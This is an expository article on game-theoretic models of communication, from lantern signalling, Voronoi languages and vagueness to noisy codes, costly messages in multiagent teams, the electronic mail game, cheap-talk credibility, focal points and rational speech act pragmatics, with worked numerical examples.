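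The first player's strategy therefore assigns a truth value to every variable. The second player matches chance's pick one time in three, so with good play the expected payoff equals the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies. This payoff can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Chu and Halpern add that getting a fixed fraction of the best payoff is equally hard. Proving this for fractions below 7/8 would require harder games than the ones in this proof. If each clause has three different variables, choosing truth values by coin toss already satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

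The theorem doesn't directly cover the lantern game, in which the captain sees the sexton's move, but choosing the best set of actions there is also NP-hard. If all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the states are equally likely, the players must choose a fixed number of actions so that at least one of them pays off in as many states as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. These results concern the worst cases of large problems, and a sexton with a handful of states can compare all the codes.

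### States on a scale or a map

A small error often does less harm than a large one, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the version with zero bias and all states between 0 and 1 equally likely, both players lose the squared distance between the state and the captain's action.

If a message covers an interval of length L, the captain's best action is the midpoint, and the average loss within the interval is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so a code with n intervals has an expected loss of

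(L₁³ + L₂³ + … + L_n³)/12.

Since the lengths must add up to 1, the sum is smallest when they are all equal. The loss is then n · (1/n)³/12 = 1/(12n²), so doubling the number of messages cuts it to a quarter, from 0.083 with one message to 0.021 with two and 0.005 with four.

The alternating procedure finds this code. Suppose there are two messages and the captain starts with the actions 0.1 and 0.3. The sexton puts the cut between messages at 0.2, halfway between the two actions. The captain then moves his actions to the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.1 and 0.6, and the loss is 0.043. In the next round, the sexton moves the cut to 0.35, the captain responds, and the loss falls to 0.026. The round after that lowers it to 0.022. Each round halves the distance between the cut and 1/2.

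Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel prove in *Voronoi Languages* (2009) that the equal division is the only strict equilibrium in this case, apart from swapping the messages. They also study states with several dimensions, such as colours or positions on a map. Each message leads the receiver to one point, its prototype, and the sender uses the message whose prototype is nearest to the state. On a map, the border between two messages therefore runs along the straight line of points equally far from both prototypes.

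Every category is therefore convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it also contains all the points between them. Mathematicians call this kind of division a Voronoi tessellation. The receiver places each prototype at the best single guess for its category, which under squared loss is the average of the states in it. Jäger and colleagues call a code that meets both conditions a Voronoi language. They prove that the strict equilibria are exactly the Voronoi languages that use every message, and that the best code is always one of them.

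A Voronoi language is not always the best code. Two messages can divide a square into two rectangles, with a loss of 5/48 (0.104), or into two triangles along the diagonal, with a loss of 1/9 (0.111). Both codes are strict equilibria, but if both players tilt the diagonal border a little and then respond to each other, they drift towards the rectangles.

Players can get stuck more firmly in an inferior code when the district is a rectangle. If it is 10 miles long and 9 miles wide, the best border cuts the long sides in half, and the expected loss is 8.8 square miles. A border that cuts the short sides in half has an expected loss of 10.0 square miles, but the two steps lead back to it after any small disturbance. By the formula of Jäger and colleagues, this stops being true once the short side is less than about 82 percent of the long one.

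For larger vocabularies, a computer program drew states at random, assigned each to its nearest prototype and moved each prototype to the average of its states. K-means clustering, a statistical method for sorting data into groups, uses the same assigning and averaging steps. With many messages and equally likely states, the categories came to look like a honeycomb. Regular hexagons lose about 4 percent less than squares of the same area. When some states were more common than others, the categories were small around common states and large around rare ones.

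### Technical languages in firms

Economists have found a similar pattern for states with no natural order. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) models a salesman who learns a customer's problem and describes it to an engineer using one of at most K words. The engineer then has to work out which of the problems covered by that word the customer has. This diagnosis costs d(n), which rises with the number n of problems the word covers. If the salesman uses word k with probability p_k and it covers n_k problems, the expected cost of diagnosis is Σ p_k · d(n_k).

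An efficient code has precise words for common problems and broad words for rare ones. If a problem under a broad word were more frequent than one under a narrower word, the firm could swap them. Both words would stay as broad as before, but the more frequent problem would be cheaper to diagnose. A code also saves more when a few problems are much more common than the rest. If one problem has probability p, above 1/3, and two others share the remaining probability equally, the best two-word code has an expected diagnosis cost of 2 − p when d(n) = n, which falls as p rises.

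This result differs from the earlier example, in which the rarest state got its own message, because Crémer and colleagues treat a delay as equally costly for every problem. Take four problems with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two words, and d(n) = n. If each word covers two problems, the average cost is 2. Reserving a word for the rarest problem raises it to 2.8, the most of any code that uses both words. Now suppose that a delay is ten times as costly for the rarest problem. Reserving a word for it then costs 3.7, the least of any code, compared with 3.8 for an even split. The rule about precise words still holds if we rank problems by frequency times stakes instead of frequency alone.

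Crémer and colleagues also consider one engineer who serves two salesmen with different customers, when none of the three can learn more than K words. They prove that both salesmen should use the same K words, chosen for the average mix of customers. For example, suppose there are six problems and K is 5. If one salesman sorts the problems into three pairs and the other sorts them into two groups of three, the engineer must learn three plus two words, which is the limit. If both salesmen use the same five words, four problems can each have their own word and only two need to share one.

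The authors concede that this result is too strong because it depends on a fixed limit on vocabulary. An engineer who could learn extra words with some effort might well learn a few that only one salesman uses.

A shared code is not always best for two departments that each have their own engineer. It can never lower the average cost of diagnosis, because each department's own code would fit its customers better. The benefit of a shared code is that the departments can pass work between them. If that benefit is too small, they should keep separate codes, and a firm can also employ a translator. Separate codes are dangerous when people must work together without a translator. Crémer and colleagues recount how two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing everyone aboard. Among other confusions, the air force used "aircraft" to include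 helicopters, while army pilots took it to exclude them.

### Whether vague words can help

All the codes above draw sharp boundaries, but ordinary language often doesn't. For example, no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. Lipman asks why people tolerate this vagueness, and writes in his abstract that he doesn't know.

Lipman's argument uses the common-payoff game with any number of messages. If the speaker doesn't randomise, each word corresponds to a definite set of states, so even a broad word is precise. For a word to be vague, the speaker must randomise, sometimes using it for a given height and sometimes not. Players with a common payoff never need to do this, so a vague code can at best match a precise one and will usually do worse.

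In Lipman's example, you must collect a stranger, Mr X, from an airport where two other people are waiting. You can see who is tallest and who is shortest, but you can't measure anyone, and you may approach only one person. All heights on a scale from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A friend who knows Mr X's height can send you one of two words. In the best code, one word means he is above the median height, so you approach the tallest person, and the other means he is below it, so you approach the shortest. You find Mr X with probability 0.583, compared with 1/3 if your friend says nothing. If your friend could tell you his exact height, the probability would rise only to 0.63. In another equilibrium, one word means "middling" and the other means "very tall or very short". When you hear the second, you pick at random between the tallest and the shortest. This code succeeds with probability 0.43.

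Lipman considers several defences of vagueness. One is that speakers can't observe heights exactly. He answers that the state is then whatever the speaker did observe, and the best code divides those observations sharply. Another is that "tall" means something different for a newborn and a basketball player, but a precise code could have a separate cut-off for each context. A third is that people learn words from examples and never discover the exact boundary, but he replies that they could look it up and use a tape measure. He thinks the standard model is missing something, perhaps that people's view of the world is vague before they say anything. He doesn't conclude that people would be better off without vague words.

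Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reject this definition of vagueness. A mathematician who writes "x ≤ y" on some days and "y ≥ x" on others is randomising, but neither expression is vague. On their account, a word is vague if its meaning contains an unspecified quantity. For example, "around 40" means "between 40 − t and 40 + t" for some unstated t.

They give an example in which such a word helps. A speaker has a rough idea of how many people attended an event, and the number is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80. Before hearing anything, the listener thinks all nine numbers are equally likely. The table shows the speaker's belief and what the listener believes after each of two messages. Where a row covers two numbers, each has the probability shown.

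| Number attending | Speaker's belief | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 or 50 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 or 60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 or 70 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 or 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last column follows from the listener's uncertainty about t, which could equally well be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An attendance of 40 fits all five values of t, 30 and 50 fit four, and so on down to 0 and 80, which fit one. Égré and Spector measure the distance between the speaker's and listener's beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are identical. The divergence is 0.65 after "around 40" and 0.89 after "between 10 and 70". A narrower interval would rule out numbers that the speaker considers possible, which would make the divergence infinite.

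This is consistent with Lipman's theorem. The speaker can always choose the same message for the same belief, so the code needs no randomisation, which makes it precise in his sense. In a postscript, Lipman points out that the comparison leaves out messages that state probabilities directly. If using those carried no penalty, a code that divides the speaker's possible beliefs sharply would do at least as well as "around 40". Égré and Spector accept that a full account should include such messages and a penalty for using them.

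The vague word's value also depends on what the listener has to decide. A listener who must name one number, and loses the square of the error, will say 40 after either message, so the closer match between beliefs does not improve the payoff. The closer match could matter to someone deciding how many spare chairs to put out, since that depends on how likely the extreme numbers are.

Vagueness might also persist without being useful. Franke argues in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* that it arises naturally across a population because people learn words from different experiences and perceive things differently. Even if each speaker had a sharp boundary for "tall", the word would still be vague to a listener who doesn't know which boundary the speaker uses.

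## Allowing for noise and for the cost of talking

So far, every message has reached the captain as the sexton sent it and has cost nothing. Now suppose fog makes the captain misread the signal one time in ten, so that he sees two lanterns when the sexton shows one, or one when the sexton shows two. As in the first example, the troops go by water with probability 0.6 and by land with probability 0.4, and preparing for the right route gives a payoff of 1. If the captain acts on what he sees, the expected payoff is 0.9.

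### Repeating a signal

The sexton can show his signal three times, far enough apart for the errors to be independent, and the captain can go by the majority. He then prepares for the wrong route only if he misreads at least two of the three showings, which happens with probability

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The payoff rises to 0.972, and five showings would cut the error to about 0.009. Two showings raise the payoff only to 0.918, because the captain's two readings cancel out when they disagree and he then relies on the prior.

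Going by the majority is no longer best if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose preparing correctly for a water crossing has a payoff of 10, while preparing correctly for a march by land still has a payoff of 1. For each route, the captain should multiply its prior probability, the payoff from preparing for it correctly, and the probability of seeing what he saw if the troops took it. He should then prepare for the route with the larger product. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (Hernández and von Stengel, 2014) treats communication over an unreliable channel as a game, and this rule is the receiver's best response in that game. The table gives the products for any one order of the readings from three showings.

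| Readings of "water" out of three | Product for water, if it pays 1 | Product for water, if it pays 10 | Product for land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4374 | 4.374 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 0.486 | 0.0036 |
| 1 | 0.0054 | 0.054 | 0.0324 |
| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.2916 |

When the payoff is 1 for both routes, the larger product always agrees with the majority. When the payoff for water is 10, the captain prepares for water after even one reading of "water". He then misses one crossing in a thousand, but he prepares for the wrong route on 27 percent of land nights. Overall he is wrong 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent under majority decoding, yet the expected payoff rises from 6.22 to 6.29.

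With only one showing, the captain should ignore the lanterns. Even if he reads "land", the product for water is 0.6 · 10 · 0.1 = 0.6, against 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36 for land. When the stakes are this uneven, a single foggy signal can't improve his choice, although three can.

### When a code is stable

In Hernández and von Stengel's game, the sender gives each state a *codeword*, a string of one or more signals, and the receiver decodes whatever string arrives as one of the states. Both players earn a positive payoff if the receiver decodes the state correctly and nothing otherwise, but their payoffs for a given state may differ. A code is a *Nash code* if, when the receiver plays a best response to it, the sender cannot raise the chance of correct decoding in any state by sending a different string.

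Some codes fail this test. In one of their examples the sender has three signals, here called A, B and C, and sends one of them once. The table gives the probability of each thing the receiver may see.

| Signal sent | Arrives as A | Arrives as B | Arrives as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

There are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The receiver earns 6 for decoding state 0 correctly and 4 for state 1. Suppose the sender uses A for state 0 and B for state 1, leaving C unused. The receiver decodes A as state 0 and B as state 1. If C arrives, the receiver multiplies each state's probability by its payoff and by the chance that its signal arrives as C. This gives ½ · 6 · 0.15 = 0.45 for state 0 and ½ · 4 · 0.25 = 0.50 for state 1, so the receiver decodes C as state 1. In state 1, the sender then succeeds with probability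 0.75 by sending B and 0.80 by sending C. The sender will switch to C, so the code is not a Nash code.

If the sender's payoffs are also 6 and 4, this instability helps both players. The switch to C raises their expected payoff from 3.6 to 3.7, and the receiver's response, decoding B as state 0, raises it to 3.75. In the original example, though, the sender earns 2 for state 0 and 8 for state 1. The switch then raises the sender's payoff from 3.7 to 3.9, but the receiver's response lowers it to 3.25. The first code is the best of all for the sender, but the sender cannot keep to it because switching raises its payoff until the receiver responds.

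Hernández and von Stengel prove that a code with the highest possible payoff for the receiver is always a Nash code. Suppose the sender could gain by changing the codeword for one state while the receiver's decoding stayed the same. The receiver would then decode that state correctly more often, and every other state as often as before, so the receiver would gain too. Adapting the decoding to the new code could only add to this gain, so the old code was not the receiver's best.

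The argument changes only one codeword, so it also covers any code in which the receiver would not want to change any single codeword. One such code uses A for state 0 and C for state 1. It is stable and earns 3.75, although swapping the two codewords would earn 3.8.

Hernández and von Stengel consider the case of only two signals. They assume that each signal sometimes turns into the other, that the two error probabilities add up to less than 1, and that errors are independent. Every code is then a Nash code, provided the receiver breaks ties sensibly. Suppose the receiver decodes a string as state i, and one digit is changed to agree with the codeword for i. The change makes i more likely relative to every state whose codeword has the other digit there, and doesn't change its likelihood relative to the rest, so the receiver still decodes the string as i. The strings decoded as i therefore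 cluster around its codeword, and sending that codeword gives the best chance that the receiver decodes i.

The proviso about ties matters because a careless tie-breaking rule can break up the cluster. Suppose four equally likely states have the codewords 000, 100, 010 and 001, and each digit flips with probability 0.1. The string 101 is equally good evidence for 100 and 001, and the receiver decodes it as 001. The string 111 is equally good evidence for 100, 010 and 001, and the receiver decodes it as 100. If the receiver also decodes 110 as 100, a sender who wants to convey 100 succeeds with probability 0.819 by sending 100 and 0.891 by sending 110. To rule this out, a state's chance of winning a tie must not increase when more states join it. Choosing among the tied states with equal probability meets this condition, as does a fixed order of priority.

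The theorem can also fail if one of the two signals is always received correctly. Some strings then cannot arrive if the sender follows the code, so the receiver may decode them in any way, and the sender may gain by producing one of them.

The theorem covers every code with two signals, including bad ones. The sexton could show one lantern three times for land, and one, one and then two for water. Only the last showing carries information, so the captain errs 10 percent of the time. If the sexton changes his signal for water to two lanterns three times but the captain still looks only at the last showing, the error stays at 10 percent. It falls to 2.8 percent once the captain goes by the majority of the three showings.

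Hernández and von Stengel, citing earlier work, note that noise can raise equilibrium payoffs when the players' interests differ. It cannot raise the best payoff available to players who share the same interests. With a clean channel, they could imitate the noise by garbling their messages at random, and some strategy without randomising would do at least as well.

### When a message is worth its cost

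Repetition takes time and effort. If each showing of the lanterns costs c, three showings beat one only if the two extra showings cost less than the 0.072 they gain, so c must be below 0.036. Going from three to five is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.01. For cooperating machines, the cost may come from the bandwidth a message uses or the risk of revealing information to competitors, as Goldman and Zilberstein point out in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. The sexton runs a similar risk with the British patrols.

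Suppose the fog has lifted and the sexton may also leave the steeple dark, which costs nothing. Let a₀ be the captain's action when he sees no light and a_m his action after message m. In state s, sending m instead of staying silent changes the common payoff by

u(a_m, s) − u(a₀, s) − c.

The sexton should therefore speak only if the gain from changing the captain's action exceeds c. If the sexton is unsure of the state, he compares expected payoffs given what he has seen.

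The captain knows this rule, so he learns something from silence. Let S₀ be the set of states in which no message is worth its cost. After silence, the captain should give each state s in S₀ the probability μ(s) divided by the total prior probability of S₀, and rule out all other states. The action a₀ must be the best one under these new beliefs, and it may differ from the best action under the prior.

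If lighting the steeple lowers the shared payoff by 0.2, using a separate light signal for each route yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Lighting the steeple only for land, the rarer route, yields 1 − 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.92, and the captain still learns the route every time, since silence then means water. Lighting it only for water is also an equilibrium, but yields 0.88. So when sending a message lowers the payoff, silence should usually stand for the most common state.

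Noise can reverse this advice. Suppose the men use the light for land, and fog hides a lit steeple one time in ten. A dark steeple then means water with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 94 percent, so the captain who sees no light should prepare for water if preparing correctly pays 1 on either route. But if preparing correctly for land pays 20, land is worth 0.04 · 20 = 0.8 to him and water only 0.6. He would prepare for land whether or not he saw a light, which makes the signal useless. The men should then use the light for water and let darkness mean land, so that a hidden light leads to the less serious mistake.

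### Teams that decide when to speak

A team whose members observe and act many times has to make this choice repeatedly. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) built a general model of such teams in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. At each step, every member observes something about the world, sends a message or stays silent, hears the others' messages and then acts. All members receive the same reward, minus the cost of any messages.

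If messages are free, the members can do no better than tell each other everything they observe, as in the lantern game. Planning for the team is then about as hard as planning for a single agent who receives all the observations.

Planning is much harder when sending messages reduces the team's reward. In general, with two or more members, deciding whether any policy reaches a given total reward is then NEXP-complete, as it is when the members cannot talk. Researchers have proved that no fast general method exists for NEXP-complete problems, whereas they only suspect this for NP-complete problems like the one Chu and Halpern studied.

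Practical systems therefore use simpler rules. Tambe's earlier program STEAM lets a member who sees that the team has reached a goal announce it if

τ · C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that some teammates will not notice by themselves, C_mt is the cost if they carry on needlessly, and C_c is the cost of the message. This is the sexton's rule with a rough estimate of the gain.

Pynadath and Tambe tested STEAM on two simulated helicopters. An armed escort and a lightly armed transport fly across enemy territory, with a radar unit at an unknown point on their route. The transport flies low and slowly to avoid detection until it learns that the escort has destroyed the radar. The escort can report this at a cost, but the transport may also see the destruction itself. They varied the cost of the message and how easily the transport could see the event, and compared STEAM with policies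 of always announcing, never announcing and announcing optimally. They concluded that STEAM tends to communicate too much in a significant range of settings.

They also derived an exact rule for whether a member who learns that the team has reached its goal should announce it, assuming no other messages about it will follow. The member averages over everything that may have happened so far and may happen next, with and without the announcement. The number of these possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the exact rule is too slow for most real tasks.

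Goldman and Zilberstein developed a closely related model, in which speaking is likewise an explicit choice alongside ordinary actions. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, examine a common shortcut for models of this kind, which is to decide as if the present step were the only chance to talk. In their version, a single call costs C and makes all agents share what they know. Agent i, in situation s_i, values a call at

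Σ P(s_j) · [V*(s_i, s_j) − C − V(s_i, s_j)],

where the sum runs over the situations s_j that agent j may be in. V is the expected reward under the current plan, and V* is the reward if both agents replan with shared information. The agent calls if the result is positive.

The shortcut ignores the information in a partner's silence. Becker and colleagues give the example of Alice, who goes out to buy ingredients, and Bob, who starts cooking at home. Bob knows that Alice would have called if anything had gone wrong, yet by the formula he should keep calling to ask whether the shop has run out or her car has broken down.

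They also give a numerical example. One agent finds an item that is equally likely to be type A or B, while a second agent heads for a site that is useful only if the item is A. If the item is B, the team earns 12 if the first agent calls and 2 if it doesn't, so the first agent should call whenever the cost of a call, C, is below 10. The second agent, applying the formula without allowing for the first agent's readiness to call, values a call at 5 − C. It therefore always calls if C is below 5, and the team pays C every time. If the second agent relied on the first to call when the item is B, the team would pay C only half the time and lose nothing.

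Agents can also speak too early if they treat the present as their only chance to talk. Suppose a call uses up 3 units of payoff and is equally likely to bring in 10 units or none. Calling now has an expected net value of 5 − 3 = 2. If the agent will know at the next step whether the call is needed, and the delay does no harm, waiting has an expected net value of ½ · (10 − 3) = 3.5.

Researchers are still working on how to design messages and actions together. *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who decide at every step whether to share information at a cost.

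### The electronic mail game

When a message may get lost, the sender might want a confirmation, and the receiver might then want to know that the confirmation arrived. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows how this can go wrong. Morris and Shin retell it in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) as a story about two generals on separate hills.

The first general knows whether the enemy in the valley is prepared, but the second does not. The enemy is prepared with probability 0.2. If it is unprepared, a messenger sets out to tell the second general. Whenever a messenger arrives, another sets out in the opposite direction to confirm it, and this continues until a messenger gets lost, which happens with probability 0.01 on each trip. If both generals attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. A general whose attack fails, because the enemy is prepared or because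 he attacks alone, gets −10. A general who stays in camp gets 0, whatever happens to the other.

With these payoffs neither general ever attacks in equilibrium, however many messages arrive. The argument goes one message at a time.

1. The first general stays in camp if he knows that the enemy is prepared.
2. If the second general has heard nothing, either the enemy is prepared or the first messenger got lost. The probability that the enemy is prepared is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 · 0.01), or about 0.96, so he stays in camp.
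3. Suppose the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared but has received no confirmation. Either his own messenger got lost or the confirmation did. The first possibility is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.503, and in that case the second general stays in camp. Attacking therefore earns at most 0.497 − 0.503 · 10, or about −4.5, so the first general stays in camp too.
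4. If the second general has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, he reasons in the same way. His confirmation probably got lost, and a first general without a confirmation does not attack.

The same step rules out an attack after two messages, three messages and so on. Each general may know that the enemy is unprepared, and know that the other general knows it, but his own last message is always more likely than not to have been lost.

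The argument depends on a general getting 0 if he stays in camp while the other attacks alone. With an exactly common payoff, both would get −10. Suppose the second general attacks whenever he has received at least one message, and consider the first general at step 3 again. Attacking still earns him about −4.5, but staying in camp now earns 0.497 · (−10), or about −5.0, because the second general may have received the message, in which case he would attack alone. So the first general should attack.

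Morris and Shin compare several joint plans for generals with a common payoff. With the numbers above, their formulas give the following values.

| First general attacks | Second general attacks | Expected common payoff |
|---|---|---|
| If the enemy is unprepared | Always | −1.2 |
| If the enemy is unprepared | After at least one message | 0.712 |
| After at least one confirmation | After at least one message | 0.705 |
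| Never | Never | 0 |

The best plan is to act on the first message. Waiting for a confirmation does not remove the risk of a lone attack, since the second general will attack alone if the confirmation gets lost. Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability d, a messenger gets lost with probability e, and a failed attack loses M. The best plan then earns (1 − d) · (1 − (M + 1)e). As e falls to zero, this approaches 1 − d, the most that any plan could earn with perfect communication, which is 0.8 when d is 0.2.

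Computer scientists had earlier studied a stricter version of the problem, in which the generals must never risk a lone attack. When messages are unreliable, the generals can meet this requirement only by never attacking. Generals who maximise their expected payoff can accept a small risk of attacking alone. But never attacking is still an equilibrium, because if one general is sure to stay in camp, the other can only lose by attacking.

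Even with separate payoffs, the generals can coordinate if they do not have to send confirmations. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, make messages voluntary and costly, and find several equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages. In another, the informed player sends a single message, and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. Because the first general expects no confirmation, its absence does not make him doubt that his message arrived. He believes with probability 0.99 that it did, so attacking earns him an expected 0.99 − 0.01 · 10 = 0.89, before the cost of the message.

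## Settling what messages mean with a new partner

The generals in the electronic mail game know what a messenger's arrival means, but a sexton and captain who have never met may not share such an understanding. Suppose messages are again free and always arrive, but the two men have not agreed on what any message means.

With n equally likely states and n messages, the sexton can pair the first state with any of the n messages, the second with any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. This gives n! = n · (n − 1) · … · 1 signalling systems, each worth 1. If each man picks a system at random, the sexton's message is equally likely to stand for any of the n states in the captain's system, so the captain acts correctly with probability 1/n. With three states, the two systems agree on all three in one case out of six, on exactly one in three cases and on none in two, which averages 1/3. The captain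 would do as well by ignoring the steeple and guessing. When the states are not equally likely, guessing the most likely state does better. In the first lantern game, two randomly chosen systems earn 0.5 on average, while always preparing for water earns 0.6.

Sometimes one code has a higher payoff than all the others. Suppose the sexton has a single lamp, lighting it lowers the shared payoff by 0.2, and water is still the more likely route. As the last section showed, lighting the lamp only for land earns 0.92, more than any other code, so two strangers who each work out the optimal joint policy will arrive at the same one. When several codes tie for the best payoff, the players need another way to choose between them.

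### Using a language both players know

A sexton who can hang out a written sign may write "by land". Both men know what the words mean, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't include this knowledge, so babbling is still an equilibrium. To rule it out, economists have added assumptions about when a listener should believe plain words.

Farrell's 1993 theory of *neologisms* assumes that a sender can always say something new and be understood. Suppose the sender departs from an equilibrium by saying "the state is in the set G". The statement is credible if G contains exactly those states in which the sender would earn more by being believed than by following the equilibrium. An equilibrium passes Farrell's test if no such statement is credible. Babbling fails this test in the lantern game because the sexton gets 0 on land nights but would get 1 if the captain believed the words "by land",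 and he would lose by writing them on water nights. The same statement also rules out the partial pooling code with three states.

The argument extends to any finite game with a common payoff. Take an equilibrium whose payoff is below the highest possible in some state. For each action, add up the gains over the equilibrium payoff, weighted by the prior, across the states in which the action does better. Let a* be the action with the largest total and G the set of states in which it does better. A receiver who believes "the state is in G" can do no better than a*, because an action that did better on G would have a larger total. The sender wants to make this statement in exactly the states in G, so it is credible (leaving aside ties between actions). Therefore, only equilibria that give the full-information payoff in every state survive.

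The test can be too strict when the sender and receiver have different interests. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) note in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that typically no equilibrium passes it when the sender has a constant bias and the states are evenly spread.

Matthew Rabin's 1990 theory of credible messages starts from a behavioral assumption rather than an equilibrium. Roughly, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them whenever being believed would give the honest sender the best available result and would not tempt a sender to say the same thing when it is false. When the players share a payoff, an exact report of the state meets this condition, so rational players who accept Rabin's assumption will not babble.

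Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull (2008) instead gave players a slight preference for honesty, which matters only when honesty and dishonesty earn the same payoff. In their model, players announce what they intend to do in a coordination game, and only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable. A similar preference would destabilize babbling in the lantern game. A sexton whose captain ignores all signs might as well write the truth, and once he does, the captain should start reading the signs. But the preference would not destabilize a code in which "by land" means water and "by water" means land, because an honest sign would then send the captain to the wrong place.

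Gordon and colleagues' own argument assumes much less than a full language. The players share only an order on the messages, and both know that neither will violate it. Suppose the British force is equally likely to be small or large, the captain can call out few men or many, and both players get 2 if the response fits the force and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected payoffs when both men assume that more lanterns never mean a smaller force.

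| Sexton's rule | Captain: always many | Captain: one → few, two → many | Captain: always few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small → one, large → two | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each man, the rule that uses the lanterns *weakly dominates* his other rules, meaning it is never worse and is sometimes better. If the players discard dominated rules, only the efficient code remains. Without the shared order, the sexton could also use one lantern for a large force and two for a small one. That rule would earn 2 against a captain who reads the lanterns backwards, so no rule would dominate the rest.

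Gordon and colleagues extend the method to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender has an upward bias. If there are enough messages and a standard regularity condition holds, repeatedly discarding dominated rules leaves only the equilibrium with the most intervals. The sender then uses only the highest messages, which resembles ordinary exaggeration.

These arguments explain why people who share a language can usually rely on it, as Hsieh and Wang's unbiased senders did when they reported the state by its number. They don't help players who don't notice that their languages differ, such as the air force and army pilots who differed on whether "aircraft" included helicopters.

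### Finding a code that stands out

Strangers without a common language may still expect each other to notice the same things. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described *focal points*, the choices people make because they expect others to make them too. He asked pairs of people to name heads or tails, with an award if they matched. In one role, 16 of 22 people chose heads, and in the other, 15 of 22 did. A random pair with one person from each role would match about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses.

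The effect was larger when three players had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Of the 40 people Schelling asked, 33 wrote ABC. If we draw one person at random from each of the three roles, all three write ABC about 55 percent of the time. Three people choosing at random among the six possible orders would agree one time in 36.

For the sexton and captain, the focal point has to be a way of pairing messages with states. Using more lanterns for a larger force is an obvious candidate. The pairing for land and water is less obvious, since one man might take a single lantern to mean the more likely route, while the other man takes it to mean the route that comes first in the alphabet. Each could find his own pairing natural and wrongly expect the other to choose it too.

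If no option stands out at first, the players' past choices can make one stand out. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller (1990) studied players who repeatedly try to choose the same option, have no shared names for the options, and see both choices after each round. With three identical options, two players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they don't, exactly one option remains that neither has tried, so both can choose it in the second round and match for certain.

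With only two options, the players have no untried option left after a mismatch. They will match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, but neither has more reason to switch than the other. The best rule they can share is for each to toss their own coin every round until they match, which takes two rounds on average.

The sexton and captain can use their different roles to settle on a code if both assume that the sexton, as sender, will keep his rule and the captain, as receiver, will adjust. In the two-state game, this takes one night, provided the captain learns which route the troops took. Larger codes take more nights of feedback.

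A *partial language*, which fixes some relations among messages without fixing all their meanings, also reduces what the players have to settle. Andreas Blume (2000) studied how such languages help players to coordinate. Suppose the British are equally likely to land at any of seven places along the coast, and the sexton can show from one to seven lanterns. Both men expect the number of lanterns to follow the order of the places, but neither knows which end the other will start from. Only two codes are then possible instead of 7! = 5,040. If each man picks one of the two at random, their codes match completely half the time and otherwise match only at the middle place, so they earn 4/7 on average instead of 1/7. A landing anywhere but the middle place shows them whether their codes agree.

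### Reasoning about how the partner will interpret a message

A listener can learn something from the words a speaker chose not to use. Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square) and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The word "blue" fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the blue square is the better guess.

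Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's *rational speech act* model (2012) turns this reasoning into a calculation. It starts with a literal listener, L₀, who considers only which objects a word is true of. The speaker, S₁, favours words that this listener would understand correctly, and a pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's behaviour. If all words are equally easy to say,

S₁(word | object) ∝ L₀(object | word)^α

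L₁(object | word) ∝ p(object) · S₁(word | object),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", p is the prior, and α measures how strongly the speaker favours the clearer word.

Suppose α is 1 and the three objects are equally likely. A literal listener who hears either "blue" or "square" assigns the blue square a probability of 1/2, so a speaker who means the blue square uses each word half the time. The literal listener assigns the blue circle a probability of 1/2 after "blue" and 1 after "circle", so a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns the blue square a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

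| Object | Literal listener's belief after "blue" | Probability that the speaker says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's belief after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Blue circle | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the speaker and listener each take another turn, the probability of the blue square rises to 0.64, and with further turns it approaches 2/3. Raising α to 2 gives 0.71 after one turn. A speaker who always chose the clearest word would never say "blue" for the circle, so a listener who heard "blue" could be certain it meant the square.

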